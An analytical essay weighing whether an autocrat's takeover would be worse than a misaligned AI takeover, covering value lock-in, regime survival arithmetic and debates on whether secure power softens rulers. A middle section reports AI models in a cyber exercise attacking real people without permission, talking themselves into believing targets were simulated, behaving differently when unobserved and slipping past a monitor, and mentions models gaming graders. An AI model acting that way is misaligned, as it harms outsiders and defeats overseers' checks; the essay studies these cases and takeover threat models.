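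Others defended human rulers, arguing that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, such as their love or fear, so a human ruler would have a reason to keep some of them around. One commenter doubted this because no human has ever had enough power to do without everyone else, and a dictator might find AI companions more satisfying. Another suggested that a dictator's bad preferences would mostly concern things nearby, so distant galaxies might turn out fairly well. Someone objected that a power-hungry ruler would probably use those galaxies to extend his own life.

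One reader found Davidson's considerations persuasive but concluded the opposite, that a human takeover would be better in expectation. They disagree partly about which AIs to consider. A person deciding whether to do more alignment work should compare worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, and a nearly aligned AI is more likely to keep some human values.

### Which AIs and which humans seize power

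A human or AI that takes over the world is unlikely to have average values. Davidson thinks we know less about future AI values than about human values, so his guesses about AI cover a wider range. If only agents with bad values seize power, this wider range means that the AIs who seize it could have worse values than the humans who would, even if AIs have better values on average.

Suppose each agent is scored by how good a future it would create. For illustration, suppose AI scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while human scores follow one with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that agents seize power if and only if they score below 0.2.

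For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the scores below a cut-off c is μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a). Here a = (c − μ)/σ, φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of a.

For AIs, a is −0.8, so about 21 per cent fall below the cut-off, and the average score of that group is 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.367, or about −0.08. For humans, a is −1, so about 16 per cent fall below the cut-off, with an average score of 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.525, or about 0.095. The AIs that seize power therefore score lower on average than the humans who do, even though AIs as a whole score higher than humans.

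The bell curve for AI also gives some scores above 1, which the scale doesn't allow, but these don't affect the average of the scores below 0.2. More seriously, the curve makes more than half of the power-seizing AIs worse than an empty universe, whereas Yudkowsky's paperclip-makers would score 0. If we replace all the negative scores with 0, the averages become about 0.05 for AI and 0.11 for humans, so humans stay ahead. The spread matters more, because the AIs that seized power would average slightly higher than the humans if the standard deviation for AI were below about 0.25.

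A small chance of extreme cruelty could reverse the ranking again. Suppose 1% of the humans who seized power created a future that scored −20. The human average would then fall from about 0.095 to about −0.11, below the AI average.

Davidson objects to the calculation for a different reason. Agents that refrain from seizing power do so mainly because they respect the law and other people's freedom, rather than because their goals are good. An agent that cares only about results will want power whether its goals are kind or horrible, because power would help it achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that it had failed to give the AI good goals.

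We can put this objection into the model too. Suppose the 21 per cent of AIs and 16 per cent of humans with the least respect for rules seize power, and the correlation between respect for rules and good goals is 0.3. If both traits follow bell curves, the average goodness of goals among those who seize power is 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.684, or about 0.39, for AI and 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.305, or about 0.31, for humans. The human average is higher than the AI average only when the correlation is above about 0.53.

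The correlation may well differ between humans and AI. Davidson expects the people most willing to seize the world to be high in "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. If the human correlation were 0.8, the human average would be only 0.16, and the AI average would still be higher unless AI's own correlation exceeded about 0.65. Nobody has measured either correlation. Davidson's conclusion is plausible if developers can teach an AI good goals even when they fail to teach it restraint, but much less plausible if they fail at both together.

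### What current models suggest

Davidson judged AI mostly by the behaviour of models that had little power to do harm. By 2026, models were working for hours without supervision, and some had harmed or tried to harm outsiders. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5. The worst case was a serious attempted attack, although UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that it caused no real-world harm.

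The models often reasoned that the people they were targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise to find out how much this explained. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less marked results in models from other companies. A model's kind answers are therefore weaker evidence that it will act kindly than Davidson's argument requires.

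Anthropic found much the same in four separate incidents. Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that had been connected to the internet by a configuration mistake. Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning, which led the models to discount signs that the systems were real, and to recklessness in completing the task. One model stopped when it realised its environment was real, but it carried on in most reruns. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

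But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues also found no confirmed sabotage when they tested whether four leading models would undermine safety research. All of this fits Davidson's view that AI is less prone to cruelty than people are. It also fits his worry about drives that come from automatically scored tasks, since a model determined to finish a task can hurt people without wanting to.

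The evidence for Davidson's claim that developers can shape and monitor an AI's values is mixed. In a recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

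In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of their alignment training. A superintelligence would not have the same limits, so METR's conclusion gives little reason to think the risk from one would be low.

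Christiano was gloomier the following month, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores when it should reward them for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. An AI that took over to protect its score would probably have no interest in tormenting anyone. It might also place no value on friendship, discovery or the existence of anyone to enjoy them, and the future would then be close to Yudkowsky's 0. The result could be much better if training in decency had also left the AI with some concern for people. But tests on models that can't take over the world are weak evidence about how much of that concern would survive in one that could.

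## How long either outcome would last

If the future lasts millions of years, a dictatorship that fell after forty years and was replaced by something better would hardly change its overall value, whereas one that never fell would determine most of it. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century, but none has had soldiers who could not mutiny or a ruler who did not age, both of which superintelligence might make possible.

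### What counts as value lock-in

Value lock-in means that one set of values governs the future and is unlikely to be displaced. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) gives a more exact definition. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before then, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The term covers anything that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

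This definition concerns what is likely to happen, so a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but almost certainly never will has locked in his values. MacAskill favours this approach in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because he regards rulers who could change course but won't as a central case of lock-in.

A regime can last a long time without locking in any values. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has held power since 1949 without doing so. Values can also outlast the regime that imposed them. If a dictator left the world to an AI that enforced his religion forever, his party could disappear without ending the lock-in. MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does.

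Lock-in also differs from a slow trend that favours one side. Suppose a religion gains ground every decade because its members have large families. It may eventually dominate the world, but a change in birth rates could still reverse the trend. Its values would be locked in only once such reversals had become very unlikely. The boundary between a trend and lock-in is not sharp, so MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for cases where an event that could easily have gone differently has effects that last for much of civilisation's lifetime.

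### The arithmetic of survival

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, covering 4,587 country-years. Even if all 280 had ended by 2010, which they hadn't, only about 6 per cent would have ended in an average year. At that rate, a regime would have even odds of lasting about 11 years.

When an autocratic regime ends, another often replaces it. Iran had four leaders and two regimes between 1925 and 2010, but it remained an autocracy throughout. In the data as a whole, about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

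If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t. It has even odds of lasting ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) years, which is about 34 years when p is 2 per cent and about 6,900 years when p is 0.01 per cent. Even odds of lasting a million years would require an annual risk of about 0.00007 per cent.

Past averages can be very misleading here. Suppose a regime's annual risk of collapse is fixed, and is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is low. Averaging the two risks first, to about 1 per cent, would give a chance of only 1 in 24,000. We can therefore learn less than we might hope about a regime with superintelligence from the short lives of most autocracies. We need to know how likely it is that such a regime could make its annual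 risk tiny.

The regime's risk of losing power could also decline over time. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next twenty, 2.5 per cent in the next forty, and so on. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives the regime about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. With a constant annual risk, however small, it would eventually fall.

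### How autocracies end, and what superintelligence would change

The economist Bryan Caplan concluded in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that past totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer with better luck.

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and both regimes softened soon afterwards. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers, while Deng moved China towards a market economy. Caplan thinks that with good enough life extension Stalin and Mao might still be in power. A superintelligence might well invent such life extension. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind, then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who did die could leave an AI to enforce his wishes, if he had decided whose orders it should follow after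 his death.

Longer lives alone might do little to prolong an autocracy. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.

One of those ways is a coup. Rulers need generals, guards and police, any of whom may turn on them. If loyal AI systems did these jobs, plotters would have far fewer people to recruit, though they could still try to tamper with the AI. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about whether anyone could gather enough destructive power to threaten such a regime. When power is so centralised, a hack might do worldwide damage.

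Popular revolt threatened totalitarian regimes less than people often suppose. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), he also argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution restrains dictators. AI could make revolt harder still. Finnveden and colleagues put the 2022 cost of renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's at about $10 an hour. At that price, giving everyone on Earth a full-time AI watcher would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But they report that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the annual cost to $7 trillion. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. MacAskill expects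 a future dictator to need little surveillance, because most of the population would be AIs designed to support him.

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after twelve years and Khmer Rouge rule after four. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how a state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them into submission. Caplan thought it highly implausible that, given modern communications, the first country to make such a breakthrough could monopolize it long enough to remake world politics. MacAskill thinks a small lead could soon become decisive because AI progress would keep accelerating. Caplan's objection is stronger if progress is gradual. A rival that learns the secret six months late gains little if the leader has already disabled the rival's data centres.

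Caplan thinks the most important reason new leaders moderated totalitarian regimes was probably that the rulers had stopped believing in the system. Party elites could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Albania did, but then it would miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals. Caplan fears world government because it would remove this dilemma, since a regime with no rivals could stagnate safely. A superintelligence might remove it too, by supplying new ideas at home. The regime's AI enforcers would not envy foreigners' living standards, and its rulers might learn to alter their own minds so that they could no longer doubt.

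Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. 80,000 Hours' highly simplified calculation puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. These estimates account for the possibility that no such regime arises, so the chance of permanence should be much higher for an autocracy that already controls an aligned superintelligence.

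### Whether an AI could keep the same values

An AI's values are stored as data, which computers can copy almost perfectly. If three copies of an AI each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. A regime could also keep copies all over the world, so no local disaster would destroy them all.

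Stopping an AI's values from drifting as it learns is harder. For example, a doctrine might tell an AI to serve the working class, and machines might then take over all the work. The AI would have to decide what the doctrine now means, and its answer might gradually take it far from what the founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI, telling it what has changed, and asking it to decide. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The regime could brief several copies in different ways to see whether they agreed, and have them supervise AIs that had learned more.

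These precautions work badly against flaws that all the copies share. An argument that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all, and someone has to decide what to tell the fresh copies. A sufficiently nervous regime could avoid disturbing ideas by halting philosophy, or even technological progress. That might be safe for a world government but would be dangerous for a state with rivals.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that lasting institutions are feasible, but don't predict that anyone will build them. They are especially confident that institutions could last for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would be enough. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered, though they can't rule out every source of drift.

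### Whether rulers would want permanence

The Party's history is a reasonable objection to this, since its outlook has changed several times in about a century. Anyone who predicted its 1990 policies from its 1960 beliefs would have been badly wrong.

But the biggest of these changes, the turn to private business, came after Mao died, and Caplan thinks Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing suspected reformers such as Deng. An immortal Mao with a loyal superintelligence might have prevented the change. This reply is weaker for a party whose AI obeys the current leadership, because the leaders could go on changing their minds. The Party's values could then still change even if its rule became permanent.

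Rulers might also want to keep their options open. MacAskill allows that a dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values, but he considers serious reflection less likely under a dictatorship because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. Feeling secure might lead rulers to loosen their control, but otherwise they would have strong reasons to keep it. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and a ruler who leaves the future open risks letting his worst enemies take control of it. A ruler could also make his power permanent gradually, by deciding every ten years that this was a bad time to take risks, until nobody was able to remove him.

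### Whether a takeover would be more final

A misaligned AI that had taken over would have many of these advantages from the start. It would not age, could copy itself, and would not depend on human generals. An autocrat would have to build institutions that gave him the same security, and he could die or be overthrown before he finished. An autocracy is therefore probably easier to reverse than an AI takeover in the first few decades.

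That advantage may not last. If AI does the fighting and obeys only the ruler, a billion angry subjects may be as powerless as people living under a misaligned AI. The autocracy is more reversible because its ruler could change his mind and the AI would obey him. That would no longer be possible if the AI enforced a fixed doctrine or a dead ruler's wishes. A misaligned AI's values might drift too, especially if it failed to align its successors, but we have no particular reason to expect them to drift towards ours.

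The chance of reform can account for much of an autocracy's score. Suppose a mild autocracy scores 0.05 if it lasts for ever, but has a 20 per cent chance of reforming early into a future that scores 0.5. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.14. A cruel autocracy that would otherwise score −1 would need more than a two in three chance of the same reform to be better than an empty universe. If the score already includes these chances, treating reversibility as a separate reason to prefer autocracy counts it twice. Change can also make things worse, since a mild ruler might become cruel.

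Human extinction may not end civilisation permanently. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. An expanding AI could prevent both, so a takeover could rule out more possible futures than an extinction that left no AI behind.

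### Divided worlds

An autocracy might be permanent without ruling everyone. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by entrenching itself in one great power. Free neighbours could take in refugees and remind the rulers that people live better elsewhere. Totalitarian neighbours would do neither, and Caplan thinks a world split between a few such states, as in Orwell's *1984*, could be quite stable. The more countries there are, the greater the chance that one liberalises and makes the others look bad.

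Borders could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack, which MacAskill thinks might be true of star systems. Whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, so the balance of power at the time of settlement would matter enormously. Settlement could start soon after superintelligence. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably power small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

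An early lead in space might also let one state shut out the rest. In a Forethought discussion, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States could do this. SpaceX could give it around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. Rivals could instead agree to divide space and build AI systems to enforce the treaty, provided each side could check what the other's AI would do.

If the value of a future is the sum of the value of its parts, an autocracy does less damage when it holds only part of space. Suppose it holds 30 per cent of all resources and would score 0.05 if it held everything, while free societies hold the rest and would score 0.5. The total is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.365. A misaligned AI that controlled everything would leave no free societies to make up for what it did. But if the autocracy were cruel enough to score −2 with full control, the total would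 be −0.25, even though free societies held most of the resources. The same kinds of defences that kept the free societies safe would also stop them from rescuing the autocracy's victims.

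## Whether abundance and secure power would soften an autocracy

A permanent autocracy would be less frightening if its rulers were likely to grow kinder once nobody could threaten them. The argument for expecting this goes roughly as follows:

1. Rulers mostly repress and exploit people to keep power and wealth, not because they want people to suffer.
2. A loyal superintelligence would make a ruler's power secure and his wealth practically unlimited.
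3. So most rulers would lose their main reasons to repress and exploit.
4. Most rulers feel at least slight goodwill towards other people, and slight goodwill is enough if making everyone rich costs the ruler almost nothing.

If small drones could stop any armed uprising at once, for example, the police would have less reason to arrest people for what they say. And if superintelligence made the world economy a thousand times larger and the ruler kept 99 per cent of it, the remaining 1 per cent would still be ten times what the world produces today.

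But the same ruler could also easily afford to harm people. If he spent 0.01 per cent of that economy on punishing people he hated, he would be spending a tenth of today's world output. So even a ruler with more goodwill than ill will could be cruel, because he could afford to act on both.

### Herd's argument that secure power "purifies"

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, defends this argument and adds a bolder claim. He thinks that competition for power, rather than power itself, corrupts people, and that secure power "purifies" them. He therefore expects a ruler who starts out mildly well disposed towards others to become a better person the longer he rules.

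Herd thinks most people are ethically flexible, so their circumstances shape how they behave and eventually their character. Past rulers had terrible circumstances. A king who lost his throne might die under torture along with his family, and his advisers had every reason to flatter him. One Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and could get the truth whenever he asked.

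Herd blames most of the suffering under past dictators on incompetence, ignorance and greed. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble faced financial ruin. Herd says he learned everything he knows about late serfdom by asking AI models, so that example deserves less weight. He also thinks famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, although the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers didn't want but accepted.

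Herd would put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one person controlled a superintelligence for as long as that person liked. By "good" he means roughly a world that its inhabitants and most thoughtful people today would approve of on the whole. The early years might be bad, and everyone might have to celebrate the ruler's personal holiday every week for a thousand years. But he expects that most people would rather be a great hero for eternity than a great villain, if both are equally easy.

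He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, mostly from rulers who are extremely sadistic or have almost no empathy. He doesn't expect power to improve them. He also worries about a decent ruler who makes an enormous moral mistake and never corrects it, such as failing to recognise that some AIs can suffer.

His range is wide enough to change whether the gamble is better than an empty universe. Suppose the good outcomes score 0.5 on a scale where an empty universe scores 0. If the chance of a very bad outcome is 1 per cent, the gamble is worse than an empty universe only if that outcome scores below −49.5. If the chance is 10 per cent, any score below −4.5 makes the gamble worse.

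Herd says he is very uncertain and would rather slow AI down. He mainly compares a single ruler with a world in which many people have AIs that can invent new weapons, which he thinks would be more dangerous. His odds therefore reflect how good he expects a dictator's future to be, but he doesn't compare that future in detail with a misaligned takeover.

### cousin_it's reply and other objections

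The essay grew out of a debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, in which the two revised their statements in response to each other for about a month. cousin_it thinks history is a better guide than Herd allows, because subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them and answered to nobody. Leopold treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly, so his character alone can't explain what he did.

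Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, while a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need to take anything from his subjects. cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and they still suffered terribly. Herd attributes this to greed as well, since settlers wanted Native Americans' land, and suggests that one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone.

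Leopold's case helps separate the effects of fear from those of greed. He never visited the Congo, and its people had no way to depose him, yet his security didn't make him gentle. So the optimistic argument depends on abundance as well as security, and on the ruler feeling that he has enough. Someone who wanted every galaxy for a monument might never feel that. cousin_it adds that even a generous ruler may not be generous to existing humans, because he could create new beings that he liked better.

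Some repression also has little to do with keeping power or wealth. cousin_it imagines a well-meaning ruler who forces gay people into conversion therapy or tries to create a "New Soviet Man". Such a ruler wants to change people, and unlimited resources would make that easier. Herd expects basically good rulers to allow free speech and thought, because controlling what people think seems obviously evil. But many sincere believers have thought it their duty to suppress beliefs they considered false, so this is one of the weaker parts of his case.

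cousin_it and Herd disagree about whether the AI would talk a ruler out of self-aggrandisement. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on an AI that never second-guesses them, which would leave them free to drift into it. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked, which he thinks would feel like weakness to the sort of person who seizes control. He concedes that some rulers may ask for it anyway, because people avoid anyone who raises painful questions.

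Safety doesn't remove the desire for status, either. One commenter observed that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore want to control opinion to stay admired. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but thought that worrying about status was much less stressful than fearing that rebels would torture one's family. He said the simplest way to win admiration would be to make people's lives better, and that forced admiration loses much of its appeal. Some rulers seem to enjoy it anyway. North Korea's leaders have demanded public devotion for three generations, though they may do so partly to find out who is disloyal.

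Another commenter argued that comfort tends to make people complacent. People often improve morally because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler who can have any entertainment he likes may never feel the need. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he requests it. Even if the ruler had a small chance each day of asking the AI to help him become a better person, he might first ask it to alter his mind so that he no longer wanted to improve.

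This objection can be put mathematically. Let p be the yearly chance that the ruler starts down a good path, and q the yearly chance that he does something that closes it off forever. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that he eventually takes the good path is about p/(p + q), so unlimited time guarantees a good result only if q is zero. If p is 1 per cent and q is 2 per cent, the probability is about one in three, however long he lives.

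In reply, Herd said his argument didn't need rulers to change their values. He said the average person already has more goodwill than ill will, and only has to tell the AI to make life better for people. This answers the complacency objection, but it gives up the claim that power purifies. It relies instead on the ruler's initial goodwill, which may not extend to people the ruler considers enemies.

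In an earlier exchange, a critic doubted that a dictator would remain psychologically human for long. He might merge the AI's abilities into his own mind and remove the trait that lets people change their values in response to arguments. His concern for others could also shrink as he got used to treating people as toys. Herd replied that altering his mind might equally disrupt whatever would have made him callous. The critic thought the process would be chaotic and that few of its possible outcomes would be acceptable. Herd then suggested that a fairly good person would take care not to become someone he would now find horrifying. The critic agreed that things would probably turn out fine if such a person was careful enough, but said the objection was about rulers who start out as tyrants.

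A blunter commenter on Herd's essay said that it made excuses for wicked people. The commenter argued that decent people don't hurt others even when it would be profitable, so someone who tortures for a small profit shows that he cares almost nothing about his victims. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter and that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism. Herd may be right about profit, but a ruler who cares that little about his subjects will put any whim ahead of their welfare.

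### What wealth has done to autocracies so far

Political scientists have spent decades studying whether countries become democratic as they grow richer. In 1959, Seymour Martin Lipset linked democracy to modernisation, which included industry, cities and education as well as wealth. Rich countries are more often democratic, but this could be because wealth brings down dictatorships or because it protects democracies that arose for other reasons.

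Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. They found that a dictatorship with an income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars) had a 0.7 per cent chance of becoming a democracy in a given year. The chance rose to 6.4 per cent at incomes between $5,001 and $6,000, then fell to 3.3 per cent above $7,000. They concluded that dictatorships become more stable once they are rich enough, but the 3.3 per cent figure comes from one transition in 30 country-years. They had much better evidence that wealth protects democracies, since no democracy with an income above $7,000 fell in 619 country-years.

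Wealth and democracy might also share a cause, such as a country's colonial history. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested whether each country became more democratic as it became richer, which removes the influence of the country's unchanging features. Without this correction, in data on 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, a 2.7-fold difference in income went with a difference of 0.072 in a country's democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction reduced that figure to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, making it indistinguishable from zero.

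Others dispute this result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original paper's method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant. In *Economic Development and Democracy*, Treisman (2020) finds a strong effect over ten to twenty years in data going back to 1820. By his estimate, an autocracy with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to start holding at least minimally competitive elections within twenty years. For a transition to liberal democracy, the difference is only 23 points.

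Wealth probably does help autocracies democratise in the medium run, but it does so after the dictator leaves, which weakens the optimistic argument. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000. While they ruled, their countries' scores on a 21-point democracy scale fell by an average of 0.7 points, although much of the fall came from Hitler and Franco, who destroyed democracies at the start of their rule. In the decade after the dictators left, scores rose by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general. Economic growth also helped the dictators stay in power while they were alive.

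Wealth tends to bring democracy once a dictator has gone. A superintelligence that kept him alive and in office could prevent this indefinitely. It could also weaken the pressure for democracy that builds up while he rules. In *Income, Democracy, and Growth* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2025), the start of sustained growth makes democracy more likely because a country builds up skills and other productive resources faster, which reduces conflicts of interest and makes the elite less resistant to democracy. If machines did all the work, people's skills would add little to production, and this effect might disappear.

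### Oil, and rulers who don't need their people

Oil states are a closer comparison, because their rulers can be rich without a productive population. Treisman finds only three kinds of country with incomes above about $25,000 per person: developed democracies, a few repressive dictatorships with huge oil revenues, and Singapore, which he calls moderately authoritarian. Oil states were about as democratic as other countries until the 1970s, when oil prices soared and governments took control of the oil from international companies.

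Researchers have suggested several reasons oil might help autocrats. A ruler can buy support with cheap petrol and government jobs, so he doesn't need to bargain with his people over taxes. He may be more afraid of sharing power, because a successor could easily seize the oil. Oil also tends to crowd out manufacturing, which elsewhere brings women into paid work and increases their independence. These effects aren't inevitable, since oil hasn't held back democracy in Latin America.

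The Gulf monarchies are mixed evidence for the optimistic argument. Their rulers share a good deal of wealth with citizens whose labour they hardly need, which suggests that abundance can make autocrats generous. But the citizens still can't remove them, and the millions of foreign workers in these countries get far less. Sharing wealth also helps keep these rulers in power, whereas a ruler whose superintelligence could defeat any revolt would not need to buy support.

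David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks this is the main danger. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Once machines do the work, he expects a government to see unemployed citizens as a source of trouble, with plenty of time for activism, and competition to favour states that sideline them. He thinks people might come to see supporting ordinary humans as a waste, when the same resources could run more sympathetic virtual beings, perhaps millions of them.

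A single world ruler wouldn't face that competition and would have the resources to support everyone, but he would have no practical reason to. His subjects would depend entirely on his goodwill for that support, so it matters a great deal whether Herd is right that nearly everyone has enough goodwill to provide it.

### Cheaper control

If rulers repress to keep power, they should repress more when they feel threatened. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this in China. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this AI in the following quarter. The effect was larger when the analysis was limited to unrest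 that could be predicted partly from local weather.

The AI also seemed to reduce protests. Some weather makes protests more likely, but this effect was about a quarter smaller in places with one standard deviation more police AI, and about half as large in places with both more AI and more surveillance cameras. AI bought by other parts of the government, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just due to these places being richer or better run. A year after buying AI, local police also hired fewer officers and shifted their hiring towards desk jobs.

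This supports the claims that rulers use repression to protect themselves and that AI can make it easier. But rulers might use more repression if it becomes easier. They may stop beating protesters because the police can identify and deter people before they protest. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, which could be low because people are content or because they are afraid.

### Experiments on power

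Psychologists have also tested whether power changes people, but the evidence is weaker than popular accounts suggest. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, people who had just written about a time they held power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads that looked backwards to everyone else. Galinsky's team took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated another experiment from the same paper and found almost no effect. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is also weak evidence, because archival research has shown that the experimenters coached the guards.

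Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen's 2009 experiments fit Herd's view better. People with power were more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and boosting their sense of self-worth reduced the aggression. The experiments were small, though, and a ruler whose AI was better than him at everything might feel more incompetent than any past king. Most such experiments also give people minor powers for less than an hour, so they are weak evidence of what someone would be like after two hundred years of absolute power.

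### Rulers who relaxed and rulers who didn't

A ruler can treat his subjects better without giving up any power. Treisman's scale mainly measures how open the competition for power is, so it can miss this kind of softening. Hungary's score didn't change between 1956 and 1988 under János Kádár, even though his regime came to tolerate critics who would once have gone to prison. A country can also get much richer without its regime softening much. Income per person in Spain quadrupled under Franco, but Treisman still describes the regime in its final years as a brutal and arbitrary despotism.

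A few of the dictators on Treisman's list did open up politics while still in office. Taiwan's score rose by 6 points under Chiang Ching-kuo, and South Korea's rose by 9 under Chun Doo-hwan. But neither ruler was secure in Herd's sense. Both relied on American protection, and Chun's government conceded direct elections in 1987 after enormous protests. They shared power under pressure that a superintelligence could remove.

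The record of long-serving dictators gives some support to Herd. Treisman finds that dictators become less likely to increase repression or start military conflicts after their first year. They also become less likely to introduce democratic reforms, partly because reformers tend to lose power early. This fits a future in which a secure ruler leaves people alone but never lets them replace him.

China is the most obvious counterexample. After decades of rapid growth, the Party under Xi Jinping tightened its control of the press, lawyers and religious groups, and in 2018 it abolished the limit of two presidential terms. Treisman doesn't consider China an exception to the link between wealth and democracy, because its income per person was still below $15,000 in 2016. But growth and nearly seventy years in power evidently weren't enough to persuade the Party to loosen its control.

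Herd could reply that Xi has never been secure. Victor Shih's account, in which Party leaders fear that a rival will use AI against them, supports this. But if having no organised opposition at home and one of the world's largest armies didn't make the Party feel safe, it is unclear what would. A ruler with a superintelligence would have new things to fear, such as a hidden flaw in its loyalty or an official who had learned how to give it orders. Its assurance that he was safe would help only if he already trusted it.

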